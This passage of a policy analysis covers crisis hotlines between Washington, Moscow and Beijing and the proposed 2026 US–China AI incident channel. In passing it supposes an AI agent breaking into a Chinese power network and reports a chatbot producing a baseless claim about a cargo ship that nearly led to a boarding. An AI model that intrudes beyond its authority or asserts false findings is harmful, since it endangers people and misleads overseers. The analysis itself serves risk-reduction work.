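The line itself stayed in use. Gottemoeller and Zhukov reported in October 2023 that both governments had committed to keep sending missile launch notices through the centers under the 1988 agreement. Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that technicians periodically tested all the channels with Washington. Jody Daniel, the director of the US center, confirmed that operators in both capitals still exchanged maintenance messages and several tests a day.

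Moscow probably treated the two sorts of message differently because they served different interests. The New START reports showed Washington what was happening to Russian weapons, so withholding them was a way to apply pressure. A launch notice also protects the country that sends it, by reducing the risk that its missile test is mistaken for an attack. If this is right, the messages most likely to continue when relations break down are those the sender has its own reasons to send.

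### What ended with New START

New START expired on February 5, 2026. For the first time in decades, as Sobhan (2026), in *New START*, reports, the two countries face no limits on their nuclear stockpiles. Few of the agreements that once kept the Washington–Moscow link busy still require messages:

| Agreement | What happened to it | Traffic on the link |
|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Lapsed in August 2019 | None since 2019 |
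| Open Skies | The United States left in November 2020 | None since 2020 |
| New START | Russia suspended it in February 2023; it expired in February 2026 | About 2,000 notifications in 2022; none known since June 2023 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty and a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions | Both still produced messages in 2022, the last year with published figures | 16 notifications in 2022 |
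| 1988 launch agreement | Both governments committed in 2023 to keep using it | Launch notices, number unpublished |

Russia also left the CFE Treaty on conventional forces in November 2023, but it had already suspended its reporting under that treaty in 2007.

New START's expiry in February 2026 was mainly a legal change, because the treaty's notifications had stopped more than two and a half years earlier. Until then, Russia could have restarted the reports by ending its suspension, and both centers would have known the formats. Now the United States and Russia would first have to agree on what to report.

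The United States and Russia are not close to an agreement on New START's limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to respect them for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump praised the idea but did not take it up, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026), and his administration wants talks that include China. RFE/RL's *New START* reports that Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw denied on February 17 that there was any informal understanding to keep observing the limits. In August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two countries had no dialogue on the subject and that Moscow saw no point in proposing anything new (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

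Trump, Putin and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration, in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), has one sentence on the subject and does not mention the centers or any other channel. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders set no timetable and announced no arms control talks.

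Neither Washington nor Moscow appears to have published what the centers have carried since New START expired. On the day the treaty expired, the Russian military analyst Igor Korotchenko urged both countries to keep exchanging launch notices, which he described as a practice under New START. The 1988 agreement separately provides for these notices, so his appeal does not show whether the exchanges have stopped.

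If both governments have kept their 2023 commitments, the link now carries launch notices, a few messages about nuclear testing, maintenance messages and a test of the line every two hours. These tests must far outnumber the messages, because neither country tests long-range missiles anywhere near 2,000 times a year. The operators still get practice, but translators and the agencies that receive the messages get much less.

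The link outlasted New START because it rests on the 1987 agreement, which has no expiry date. But that agreement requires the centers to do very little.

### The lines between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have had a direct line between their presidents since 1998. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026), a history of these channels, reports that negotiations for the line began after a military confrontation over Taiwan in 1996. The two countries also signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998, under which officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. In February 2008, after years of American requests, they agreed to set up the Defense Telephone Link, and in 2015 they added video.

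The maritime agreement provides for scheduled meetings, not emergency contact. The telephone links are meant for emergencies, but a call works only if someone on the other side is willing to talk. A notification sent through the NRRCs arrives whether or not the recipient wants to discuss it.

China and the United States agreed on something closer to notifications in 2014. The *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2014) was meant to reduce the potential for "misunderstanding and miscalculation," much like the 1987 agreement. Freeman and McFarland describe the memorandum as nonbinding and report that the two militaries chose the Defense Telephone Link as a way to pass on the information.

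### Which calls went unanswered

In 1999 the United States accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Freeman and McFarland write that President Jiang Zemin refused to take President Bill Clinton's call for several days and suspended military contacts. Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* reports that Beijing did not respond to Clinton's attempts. Karson and Koh write that Clinton made the unanswered calls over the presidential hotline. All three accounts date from decades later and none quotes an official record, so the evidence that Jiang refused the calls is stronger than the evidence that Clinton used the hotline.

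The evidence about the 2001 collision near Hainan is better, though it does not involve the hotline. On Sunday, April 1, a Chinese fighter and a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane collided over the South China Sea. The American plane landed on the Chinese island of Hainan with 24 crew members. US Ambassador Joseph Prueher recalls in The Wire China's *Eleven Days, Part I* that his embassy tried to reach the Foreign Ministry, which was not accepting calls. The ministry called him at about nine that night. US officials told the Los Angeles Times (2001) soon afterwards that he had needed almost half a day to find someone to talk to.

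In 2022, Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, put the silence at 24 hours, twice as long as Prueher's account suggests. It also reported that the presidents' hotline was not used, but Karson and Koh list the collision as a case of unanswered hotline calls, which is probably a mistake.

The 2001 delay may have been partly administrative, since Chinese government offices essentially closed on Sundays, according to the Los Angeles Times. Officials in Beijing may also have lacked facts. In ADST's oral history *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), an American participant recalls learning how the Chinese system "worked — or didn't work" between Beijing and Hainan. A center with someone on duty would have solved the weekend problem, but it could not have given Washington information that Beijing did not yet have.

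In March 2009, about a year after the agreement on the Defense Telephone Link, Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea. The US military tried to call China. "No one answered. It just rang," Kristen Gunness, then an adviser to the head of the US Navy, says in Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). Officials from the two militaries did not speak until about 24 hours later.

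In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Freeman and McFarland report that neither Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin nor General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, could reach his Chinese counterpart. Accounts differ on whether Beijing had suspended the hotline. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, relaying the South China Morning Post, reports that it did so after the visit. Karson and Koh write that Beijing never formally suspended the hotline, but cancelled enough other military dialogues to make it unusable.

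An incident six months later fits Karson and Koh's version better. In February 2023, Austin requested a call over the defense line within hours of an American fighter shooting down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Minister Wei Fenghe declined. The Chinese Defense Ministry confirmed the refusal and said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue. It did not claim that the line was suspended. This failure is the best documented because both governments acknowledged it, and it had nothing to do with equipment or staffing.

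The defense line has also worked. In the fall of 2020, Chinese leaders feared that Trump might start a military crisis before the US election. Milley used the line to assure his counterpart that no attack was coming. The Pentagon had already learned of Beijing's fears through unofficial meetings between American and Chinese experts, so Milley knew what to address.

### What the 48 hours mean

Karson and Koh write that the Defense Telephone Link requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call. Fortune describes a looser rule, under which the 2008 agreement gives each capital 48 hours or more to respond to the other's request for a call, but nothing prevents officials from talking immediately. The Jamestown Foundation also describes a 48-hour response window, as part of a process in which the two sides request, agree to and schedule a call before holding it.

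None of them quotes the agreement, so the exact rule is uncertain. The looser version is more likely, because Austin asked for a call within hours of the shootdown and the Chinese Defense Ministry objected to the atmosphere, not the short notice.

The looser rule allows a fast answer but doesn't require one, so an official in Beijing can wait two days for instructions and still comply. The NRRC agreement doesn't set a deadline for replies either, but the sender can deliver a message without first getting a reply.

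### The recovery since 2023

Military contacts have gradually resumed. The two governments agreed in November 2023 to reopen the line but used it little, according to UA.News. Austin spoke with the new Chinese defense minister, Dong Jun, in April 2024 (Robertson, 2024, *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*). The Chinese commander responsible for the Taiwan Strait met the head of US forces in the Pacific at a conference in Canada that opened on August 31, 2026, according to *Taiwan region must understand signals from the China-US theater commanders’ meeting* (2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

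On September 26, 2026, China's Foreign Ministry announced that China and the United States would speed up and finish work on a memorandum on crisis communication. Military officials then held the fourth meeting of a working group on the subject in Washington on November 2 and 3, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), which gives the US account, mentions additional channels and faster ways to communicate, but no specific agreement. Under the maritime agreement, officers met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai from November 18 to 20, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

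These meetings show that China is willing to build channels when relations are improving, as earlier American negotiators also found. Freeman and McFarland describe a cycle in which Beijing suspends contacts during a crisis and negotiates new mechanisms once it has passed. The same improvement in relations produced both the AI incident channel and the planned crisis memorandum, so China's agreement to the channel is weak evidence that Beijing will answer it in the next dispute.

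### Why Beijing leaves calls unanswered

Many American and Chinese experts think Beijing often refuses calls on purpose. Wang Xue, a researcher at Nanjing University quoted by the Jamestown Foundation, writes that China delays communication "to demonstrate resolve and exert pressure." Ely Ratner, a senior Pentagon official, told the Senate in 2023 that China shut channels down or reopened them to show how it felt about the United States.

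Beijing has a further reason for refusing. Freeman and McFarland argue that Chinese leaders see hotlines as seatbelts for a speeding driver, because hotlines make American military operations near China safer and therefore more likely. An American commander who can quickly explain away a collision has less reason to keep his planes at a distance. The Soviet Union could have raised a similar objection, but it and the United States both feared a surprise nuclear attack. Chinese experts quoted by Freeman and McFarland consider China the weaker side, which makes it value secrecy more and reassurance less.

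The 2020 call fits this explanation well, because Beijing answered when it feared an attack. The Jamestown Foundation treats the pattern as a rule, reading silence as a sign that Beijing sees no immediate danger of escalation and an answer as a sign that it is worried. American officials would take a risk by relying on this rule. Unofficial contacts had revealed China's fear in 2020 before Milley called, but there is no comparable evidence that Chinese leaders were calm each time they stayed silent.

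Some of the silence may come from how China's government makes decisions. Freeman and McFarland write that officials avoid talking to Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days, and that a junior official who spoke up could face accusations of foreign influence. Even the defense minister has little authority to make decisions. Dong was not on the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, when the Jamestown Foundation published its analysis.

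David Sedney, who negotiated the defense line for the Pentagon, says that when Americans raised anything sensitive, the Chinese staff who answered would promise to check with their leaders, and then nothing would happen. This could have been a deliberate snub, but staff who had no permission to say more would probably have done the same.

Another explanation is that China cuts military contacts first. Karson and Koh consider military institutions especially likely to be disrupted, and partly for that reason they want civilian agencies to run an AI channel. China's reactions in 1999 and 2022 support their view. But in 1999 Jiang also refused a call from the US president, and in 2001 the Foreign Ministry was not taking calls. In 2014 China pulled out of a joint working group on cybersecurity after the United States indicted Chinese hackers. The United States suspends civilian contacts too,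 as when it called off Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to China over the balloon. The Russian center, by contrast, belongs to the Defense Ministry and kept operating after the invasion of Ukraine.

A third possibility is that the lines lacked the kind of routine traffic that would have kept them in use. The two militaries did use the Defense Telephone Link regularly for routine communications, according to Pacific Forum, and Sedney recalls that Chinese staff answered test calls and holiday greetings. These calls showed that the phone worked but gave nobody practice in passing on unwelcome news. A Russian duty officer handling New START reports, by contrast, regularly sent Washington facts about Russian weapons.

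It is also unclear whether the trivial traffic or China's reluctance came first. Sedney says the Chinese were reluctant from the start to use the line for anything of substance. If so, the trivial traffic resulted from that reluctance, and more such traffic would have made little difference.

Deliberate refusal best explains the missed call in 2023, because China gave a political reason for not answering. Slow decisions and closed offices are at least as likely to explain the missed calls in 2001, and perhaps those in 2009. A single cause is unlikely to explain 24 years of missed calls between different offices.

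### The notifications China does send

China exchanges military information under formal agreements with other countries. In its 1996 and 1997 border agreements, China is one party and Russia and three Central Asian states together are the other. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, the parties can send notifications through diplomatic channels or any other agreed means, so China did not need to create a special center to take part.

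China also has its 2009 launch notification agreement with Russia. Gottemoeller and Zhukov presume that its notification formats resemble those of the 1988 US–Soviet agreement. They suggest that Beijing and Moscow show the formats to the other three permanent members of the UN Security Council as a starting point for a wider agreement. If the formats are similar, China already has officials who can read and write such notices.

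China's launch notification agreements with Russia show that its government can give routine notice. They are much weaker evidence that it would do so in a crisis with the United States, because China and Russia have been on good terms since the 1990s. Nobody knows whether China would keep sending Russia launch notices during a serious dispute. The closest China has come to such an arrangement with the United States is the voluntary notice it gave before its 2024 missile test over the Pacific.

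India is a more useful comparison, since Chinese and Indian troops have clashed along their disputed border. The Jamestown Foundation, citing Indian newspapers, counts at least six hotlines between local commanders along the border, who can talk immediately when a minor conflict breaks out. It describes these as the only Chinese hotlines that work without the 48-hour procedure. Local officers know firsthand what happened, and they can discuss it without settling the larger dispute.

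China's behavior toward its neighbors also supports the political explanation. It set up a naval hotline with Vietnam as relations improved, but it has left calls from the Philippines unanswered during disputes at sea.

Chinese and US officials have kept talking through bad relations before. They began regular talks in the 1950s, when their governments did not recognize each other and President Eisenhower repeatedly threatened China with nuclear weapons, and continued them until Henry Kissinger's visit to China in 1971. Freeman and McFarland concede that the meetings may have been little more than structured shouting matches, but report that the talks are credited with reducing the risk of war at several moments. Because the talks had a schedule, neither side had to decide during a crisis whether asking for a meeting would look weak.

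### What each explanation predicts for an AI channel

Suppose an AI agent run by an American company broke into a Chinese power company's network during a dispute over Taiwan, and Washington wanted to explain that it had not ordered the break-in.

If China treats contact as a political signal, Beijing might well refuse a telephone call, as it did in 1999 when the United States had also caused harm by accident. Taking the call would mean accepting an explanation before deciding what to demand in return. Beijing would be more likely to answer if it feared the break-in was the start of an attack. A written notification would reach China whether or not it took the call, but China might stop sending its own notifications, as Russia stopped its New START reports. Washington could then still use the channel to warn Beijing, but would not learn about Chinese incidents through it.

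If slow decisions are the main problem, the Chinese duty officer would receive the message but could not respond for a day or more. When setting up the channel, the two governments could remove part of the delay by giving duty officers permission to acknowledge messages. Freeman and McFarland relay a proposal by the risk researcher Christian Ruhl for a text-based hotline with a way to confirm receipt without formally replying. Washington would at least know that someone had read the warning, and the Chinese officer would not have committed his government to anything.

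If China cuts military channels first, a civilian AI office should stay reachable after the defense line is cut. The AI channel would be most likely to close too when either government suspected the other's military of being responsible for the incident, because the channel would then be part of a military dispute regardless of which ministry ran it.

If channels fail because they carry too little routine traffic, an AI channel should become more reliable the longer the two sides use it for ordinary reports, and one used only for tests should do no better than the Defense Telephone Link. But the ordinary reports would have to be substantive. Russia's suspension of New START shows that even after years of sharing information, a government may withhold it once it decides it has more to gain by doing so. An AI channel would be least vulnerable to this if it mainly carried messages that protect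 the sender, such as a warning that the sender is not behind an attack coming from its territory.

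## The 2026 AI incident channel and the proposals for staffing it

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue about AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. Officials have since discussed the dialogue often but said very little about the channel. Researchers have proposed their own designs, one of which borrows its staffing directly from the NRRCs.

### What the two governments announced

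The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) came out late on September 25, Washington time. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its three sentences on AI. According to the fact sheet, the two countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and the next exchange "will occur by November 2026." They also "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents."

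China announced the same results on September 26. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the next round of the dialogue was "to be held in November," whereas the American wording also allowed an earlier date. Both texts refer to a "next" meeting because officials had already discussed AI once in September. Neither gives a date for opening the channel.

The two governments disagree more visibly about what to call the technology. The White House claimed that the two presidents had agreed to use "super intelligence." According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's Foreign Ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, and replied that it attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording. Chinese documents still use "AI." Two offices can work together using different terms as long as they agree on which events to report.

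The Los Angeles Times traces the idea of a channel to a 2023 meeting in Woodside, California, where Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about an emergency line. When an American delegation went to Switzerland in 2024 to discuss it, Chinese officials treated the delegation's worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap." Later in 2024, in Peru, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

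An incident channel does not limit capabilities, so Beijing has less reason to see it as a trap. In May 2026 a senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel like those it had with China in other fields, but had not decided how formal to make it. After that month's summit in Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected talks on keeping powerful models from non-state actors to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took longer. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported in July that Bessent would lead the American side in AI talks planned for September.

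On September 20 Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for eight hours, according to the Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Huxiu, 2026). Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reported that Bessent then described a formal arrangement that included an emergency hotline. Within a week the official texts had replaced the hotline with a "communication channel," which could mean a telephone, a message link or just a list of contacts.

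### What November added

Bessent returned to the subject in a speech in New York on November 10. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarizes the Treasury's text, describes the channel as a way for either nation to alert the other to serious incidents "involving its models."

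If "its" means the sender's own models, the channel would work much like the NRRCs, which mainly carry reports about the sender's own forces. It would be less suited to asking the other government about an attack of unknown origin, as Washington did in 2016. But a summary of prepared remarks is weak evidence of an agreement's scope.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* had predicted that they would try to bring the hotline closer to reality. Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese readout promised more cooperation on AI. NDTV reported soon afterwards that the United States had not yet published its own account.

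The next day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody had explained what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. Bessent told CNBC the same day that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This rule covers how each military uses AI and does not require either government to send the other a message.

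The September texts and these November statements do not specify which office in each capital will run the channel, its hours, its opening date or the incidents it will cover. The next round of the dialogue could settle some of this. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed the round for November 27 and were preparing it within their economic and trade consultations, but the date comes from that report alone. In a November 24 commentary in Caixin, Gilad Abiri urges the two governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Taking up that subject as well as Bessent's would leave the dialogue less time for the channel. Trump and Xi were next due to meet in December, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

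The AI channel has gone two months without a named operator, which is in line with the 1987 precedent. The US government did not choose the State Department as host until late November 1987, and the centers opened 199 days after the signing. At the same pace, the AI channel would open in mid-April 2027. But the 1987 negotiators had settled the equipment, the languages and the first set of notifications before the signing, and the AI channel's negotiators have not announced any comparable decisions.

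### The trade officials in charge

So far, trade negotiators have led the AI talks. United Daily News reports that Bessent and his counterpart, He Lifeng, co-chaired the September dialogue. They have access to their presidents, meet often, and have kept talking during disputes over AI. On September 8, according to Huxiu, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "distillation," or training their own models on the output of American ones. The Chinese side still came to New York twelve days later, where Greer kept export controls on chips off the agenda.

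The drawback of leaving the channel in the trade talks is that trade officials bargain, and either government could withhold it to get something else, such as rare earths or access to chips. Elmgren and Koh report a similar American worry that China will demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier bilateral arrangements. They answer that neither government has a reason to withhold the channel if both feel about equally threatened by AI. They point out that Xi has warned of "technological loss of control" and that China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

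This shows that Chinese leaders take the danger seriously, but they could still use it to bargain. The channel would be safer from bargaining if the two governments moved it to other agencies once they had agreed on it. The 1987 agreement is a precedent, since a Pentagon official and a White House official led the American side in the negotiations and the State Department then ran the center.

It is harder to predict who would run the Chinese end. Huxiu wrote in late September that no Chinese body had publicly taken responsibility for the hotline and that the channel was still a concept. It also mentioned a dispute over which side decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security. The article is commentary rather than an official record, so it may overstate the dispute.

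### A voluntary channel between civilian agencies

Elmgren and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) think tank, published their provisional design soon after the Beijing summit in May. They argue that the existing hotlines lack people who can judge what an AI incident means and shared procedures for handling one. Their channel would connect only the United States and China. It would carry factual, technical information about incidents, and neither side would have to send anything. It would exclude intelligence exchanges, general disputes over AI policy and arguments about who was to blame.

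The State Department would lead on the American side. It already runs the Washington NRRC, and Elmgren and Koh expect its new Bureau of Emerging Threats to deal with AI models that have advanced cyber capabilities. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would supply the technical knowledge. It is the US government's main point of contact with the companies that build the most advanced models, and it has agreements with major American laboratories to evaluate their models before release.

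China's Foreign Ministry would be the State Department's counterpart. Sun Xiaobo, head of the ministry's arms control department, also coordinates its AI work and co-chaired an AI dialogue with Britain. The ministry lacks technical expertise, so Elmgren and Koh would pair it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's lead AI regulator, which oversees security assessments of models before deployment. The CAC is both a Communist Party organ and a state body, and they would prefer it to take part as a state body.

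One proposal for the American end is an "AI Risk Reduction Center" with a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI. This copies the NRRC's structure, with a technical deputy in place of the military one. A deputy from CAISI would know which engineer to call at an AI company and could tell whether the company's explanation made sense.

The weak point of this design is the number of offices a message would have to pass through. If an American company discovered that one of its agents had broken into a Chinese network, its warning would go to CAISI, then the State Department, then the Chinese Foreign Ministry, and then the CAC, which makes four handovers before a Chinese technical expert saw it. In 1995, Norway's notice about its research rocket got lost between only two Russian ministries.

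Elmgren and Koh suggest it would help if the CAC led on the Chinese side instead, because it could pass notifications directly to its technical experts without first sending them up the political chain. They also favor the CAC because it is close to the senior leadership. The Foreign Ministry could receive a copy of each notification at the same time. This would resemble the Russian arrangement, in which the center belongs to the ministry that knows about the missiles.

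If the channel were voluntary, neither government would need to negotiate or ratify a treaty. But the NRRCs have carried very few ad hoc messages, which suggests that governments rarely use a channel when nothing requires them to. Elmgren and Koh want regular non-emergency exchanges to keep their channel in working order. They would need to specify those exchanges quite strictly, or officials would have no more reason to send them than to send ad hoc messages.

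The Vienna Document on European armed forces has a fixed schedule even though it is not legally binding. An AI channel could work the same way if, for example, each government promised to send a monthly report even when it had nothing to report.

China may be willing to go further than IAPS proposes. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian, argues that notification cannot rest on a verbal promise and that the two governments should agree on what to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens when one of them fails to report. It also quotes someone involved on the Chinese side of the negotiations as saying that time was very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. A media account does not speak for the government in a negotiation, but American planners should not assume that a purely voluntary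 channel is the most Beijing would accept.

Elmgren and Koh also want the channel to have renewal provisions, which they see as a sign of lasting commitment. But if the AI arrangement lapsed unless both governments renewed it, either could end it during a dispute by doing nothing. An open-ended agreement like the NRRC one, which requires a year's notice for withdrawal, would be harder to end in anger.

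### What a civilian channel would leave out

A recent military case would not fit easily into a channel between civilian agencies. Huxiu relays a CNN report that in the spring of 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and a boarding operation was under way when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN cited four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson claimed not to know about the matter.

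If the boarding had gone ahead, Washington would have had to explain it to whoever commanded the nearest Chinese warships, and an AI regulator would have been little help. The two countries' defense line or their planned memorandum on crisis communication would suit such a case better, even though China tends to leave the defense line unanswered. A technical message through a civilian channel could still help afterwards by explaining how the chatbot went wrong.

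Because CNN published the ship story two days before the New York talks, Huxiu suggests that the story led to the agreement. The evidence for this is weak, as officials were already discussing an emergency channel in May and Reuters knew of the planned talks in July.

### A standing dialogue on the maritime model

Godek and Elmgren published the second IAPS proposal, which they call the AI Risk and Incident Dialogue, in September 2026, shortly before the talks. It starts with meetings, modeled mainly on the regular military talks under the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. They argue that the United States and China can sustain such talks when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both governments find them useful.

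The dialogue would have four functions:

- developing shared definitions of AI risks and incidents;
- routinely exchanging information on risks, incidents and each country's own rules;
- setting up procedures for notifying each other of incidents;
- consulting after an incident to review what happened.

A coordinating group would oversee several subgroups, each with its own lead agencies, and the two governments would introduce the parts in phases. Appointed representatives would lead the dialogue, as they did in the former US–China Strategic and Economic Dialogue. The subgroups would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry, and would cover military and civilian AI. For military AI in the physical world, Godek and Elmgren would adapt existing defense channels, including the Defense Telephone Link, so their design would cover a case like the cargo ship.

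The review function would fill a gap in the NRRC model, whose annual meetings cover only how the centers operate. After the exchange over the 2016 election, Washington and Moscow had no agreed way to examine whether the American evidence was specific enough or the Russian answer was complete. A private review might have improved the next inquiry, though it would not have settled who was responsible for the hacking.

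The maritime talks also have a better record than most US–China channels. They have existed for 28 years, and the November 2026 round in Shanghai began two days after the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, over China's objections. But China cancelled the talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan.

A series of meetings also cannot deliver a warning. The maritime agreement was three years old when American and Chinese planes collided near Hainan in 2001, and the American ambassador still spent hours looking for someone to talk to. Godek and Elmgren's dialogue would need some kind of center, or at least a list of people on call, to use the notification procedures it produced.

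For this reason, the two IAPS proposals work best together. Elmgren helped write both, and he and Koh suggest that a notification channel could be part of a standing dialogue or run alongside it. Participants in the dialogue would agree on the forms, and the channel's staff would fill them in and send them, much as experts and watch officers divided the work for the NRRCs.

### Starting with habits or with one agreement

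The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American nonprofit, emphasizes routine contact. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking." Their paper, published on September 25, describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement, but the White House announced the dialogue and the channel that evening.

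IST has itself tried to build the habit of US–China contact. Steve Kelly traveled to China around the end of April 2026 with Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network and Karson Elmgren of IAPS. In *Ahead of Beijing* (2026), they write that they went as researchers to make the American case about loss of control of AI and to listen to their Chinese counterparts. Such visits can matter to an official channel, as the unofficial meetings did before General Milley's 2020 call to Beijing.

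IST also runs CATALINK, which aims to build a resilient global communications system to prevent conflicts from starting or escalating. An AI incident could disable the network that a warning has to travel over, so an AI channel would need a second route, as the NRRCs' link had from the start. If the channel ran only over the ordinary internet, it would be most likely to fail during a severe cyberattack, when both governments needed it.

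Rose Gottemoeller and Zhukov propose bringing China into nuclear notifications gradually, starting with briefings, then one specific notification agreement, and finally a shared platform. The same order would make sense for AI. Chinese officials could first learn how the Washington center organizes its night watch and clears messages. Agreeing on a single type of notification would then force each government to name an office to send and receive it. A shared platform would come last because both governments would have to trust the same equipment.

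In September 2026 Washington and Beijing promised an AI incident channel before announcing any messages it would carry. They can still choose one type of notification and build the channel around it. Starting small also has the better record in nuclear notifications.

### The designs beside the NRRCs

The table sets the governments' announcement and the two IAPS designs beside the original link between Washington and Moscow.

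| | NRRCs | Channel as announced in 2026 | IAPS channel | IAPS dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | 1987 executive agreement, no expiry date | One sentence in each government's summit statement | Voluntary but formally recognized, with provisions for renewal | Standing dialogue informed by the 1998 maritime agreement |
| Host | State Department; Russian Defense Ministry | Not announced | State Department and CAISI; Foreign Ministry and CAC | Coordinating group, with lead agencies for each subgroup |
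| Staff | In Washington, a State Department director, a military deputy, and linguists and technicians on watch | Not announced | In Washington, a State Department director and a CAISI deputy | Technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and industry representatives |
| Hours | Around the clock | Not announced | Not specified | Regular meetings |
| Routine traffic | Treaty notifications, about 2,000 a year under New START until 2023 | Not announced | Regular non-emergency exchanges | Exchange of information on risks, incidents and domestic rules |
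| Tests of the line | Every two hours | Not announced | Not specified | Would depend on the notification procedures |
| Review meetings | At least once a year, on how the centers function | Dialogue due by November 2026 | Could use the dialogue's meetings | Regular meetings, plus a review after an incident |

The most important gap is in the row on hours. Beijing is 13 hours ahead of Washington in winter and 12 in summer, so offices open from nine to five in the two cities would never be open at the same time. A message sent from Washington at 9 a.m. on a winter Friday would arrive in Beijing at 10 p.m. If nobody was on duty at night or over the weekend, it would wait 59 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday. That is longer than the 48 hours Elmgren and Koh criticize in the Defense Telephone Link.

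A round-the-clock watch with a linguist and a communications specialist on every shift would need only about nine people, or about 13 with an AI specialist added to each shift. The United States could manage with fewer by using the NRRC's existing watch. If Congress passed the bill requiring a Mandarin translator there at all hours, the staff could receive and translate a Chinese message about AI, then telephone an on-call specialist at CAISI.

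Paul Triolo, who advises on Chinese technology policy at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that the channel would probably need "some technical staff dedicated to this function." He thinks they could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Putting them on call for the NRRC would be quicker for Washington, and the Chinese government would not have to copy this arrangement.

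The staff would also need a way to reach national leaders. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both countries' leaders. This could conflict with Elmgren and Koh's wish to send messages to experts before they go up the political chain. The simplest solution is for duty officers to alert experts and leaders at the same time in the most serious cases, under a rule that each government approves in advance.

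Neither IAPS design specifies how often to test the line. The NRRCs' practice of testing every two hours would be easy to copy if both ends had overnight staff, but impossible without them if each test required a person at both ends. Tests have limited value, though, because they cannot make a government willing to talk.

### The case for something smaller

Some experts doubt that the US–China relationship can support any elaborate arrangement. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, believes the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. According to VOA, he reasons that cooperation is harder because the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely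 for the foreseeable future." Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander want a modest technical exchange instead of an arms-control-style deal.

These doubts apply more to a treaty than to the channel, which would not limit anyone's models. McGuire concedes that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI and serve as a confidence-building measure. Chan also sees an opportunity for talks, because Trump believes the United States is ahead and so has more freedom to approve them. Trump could lose that freedom if American officials came to believe that China was catching up.

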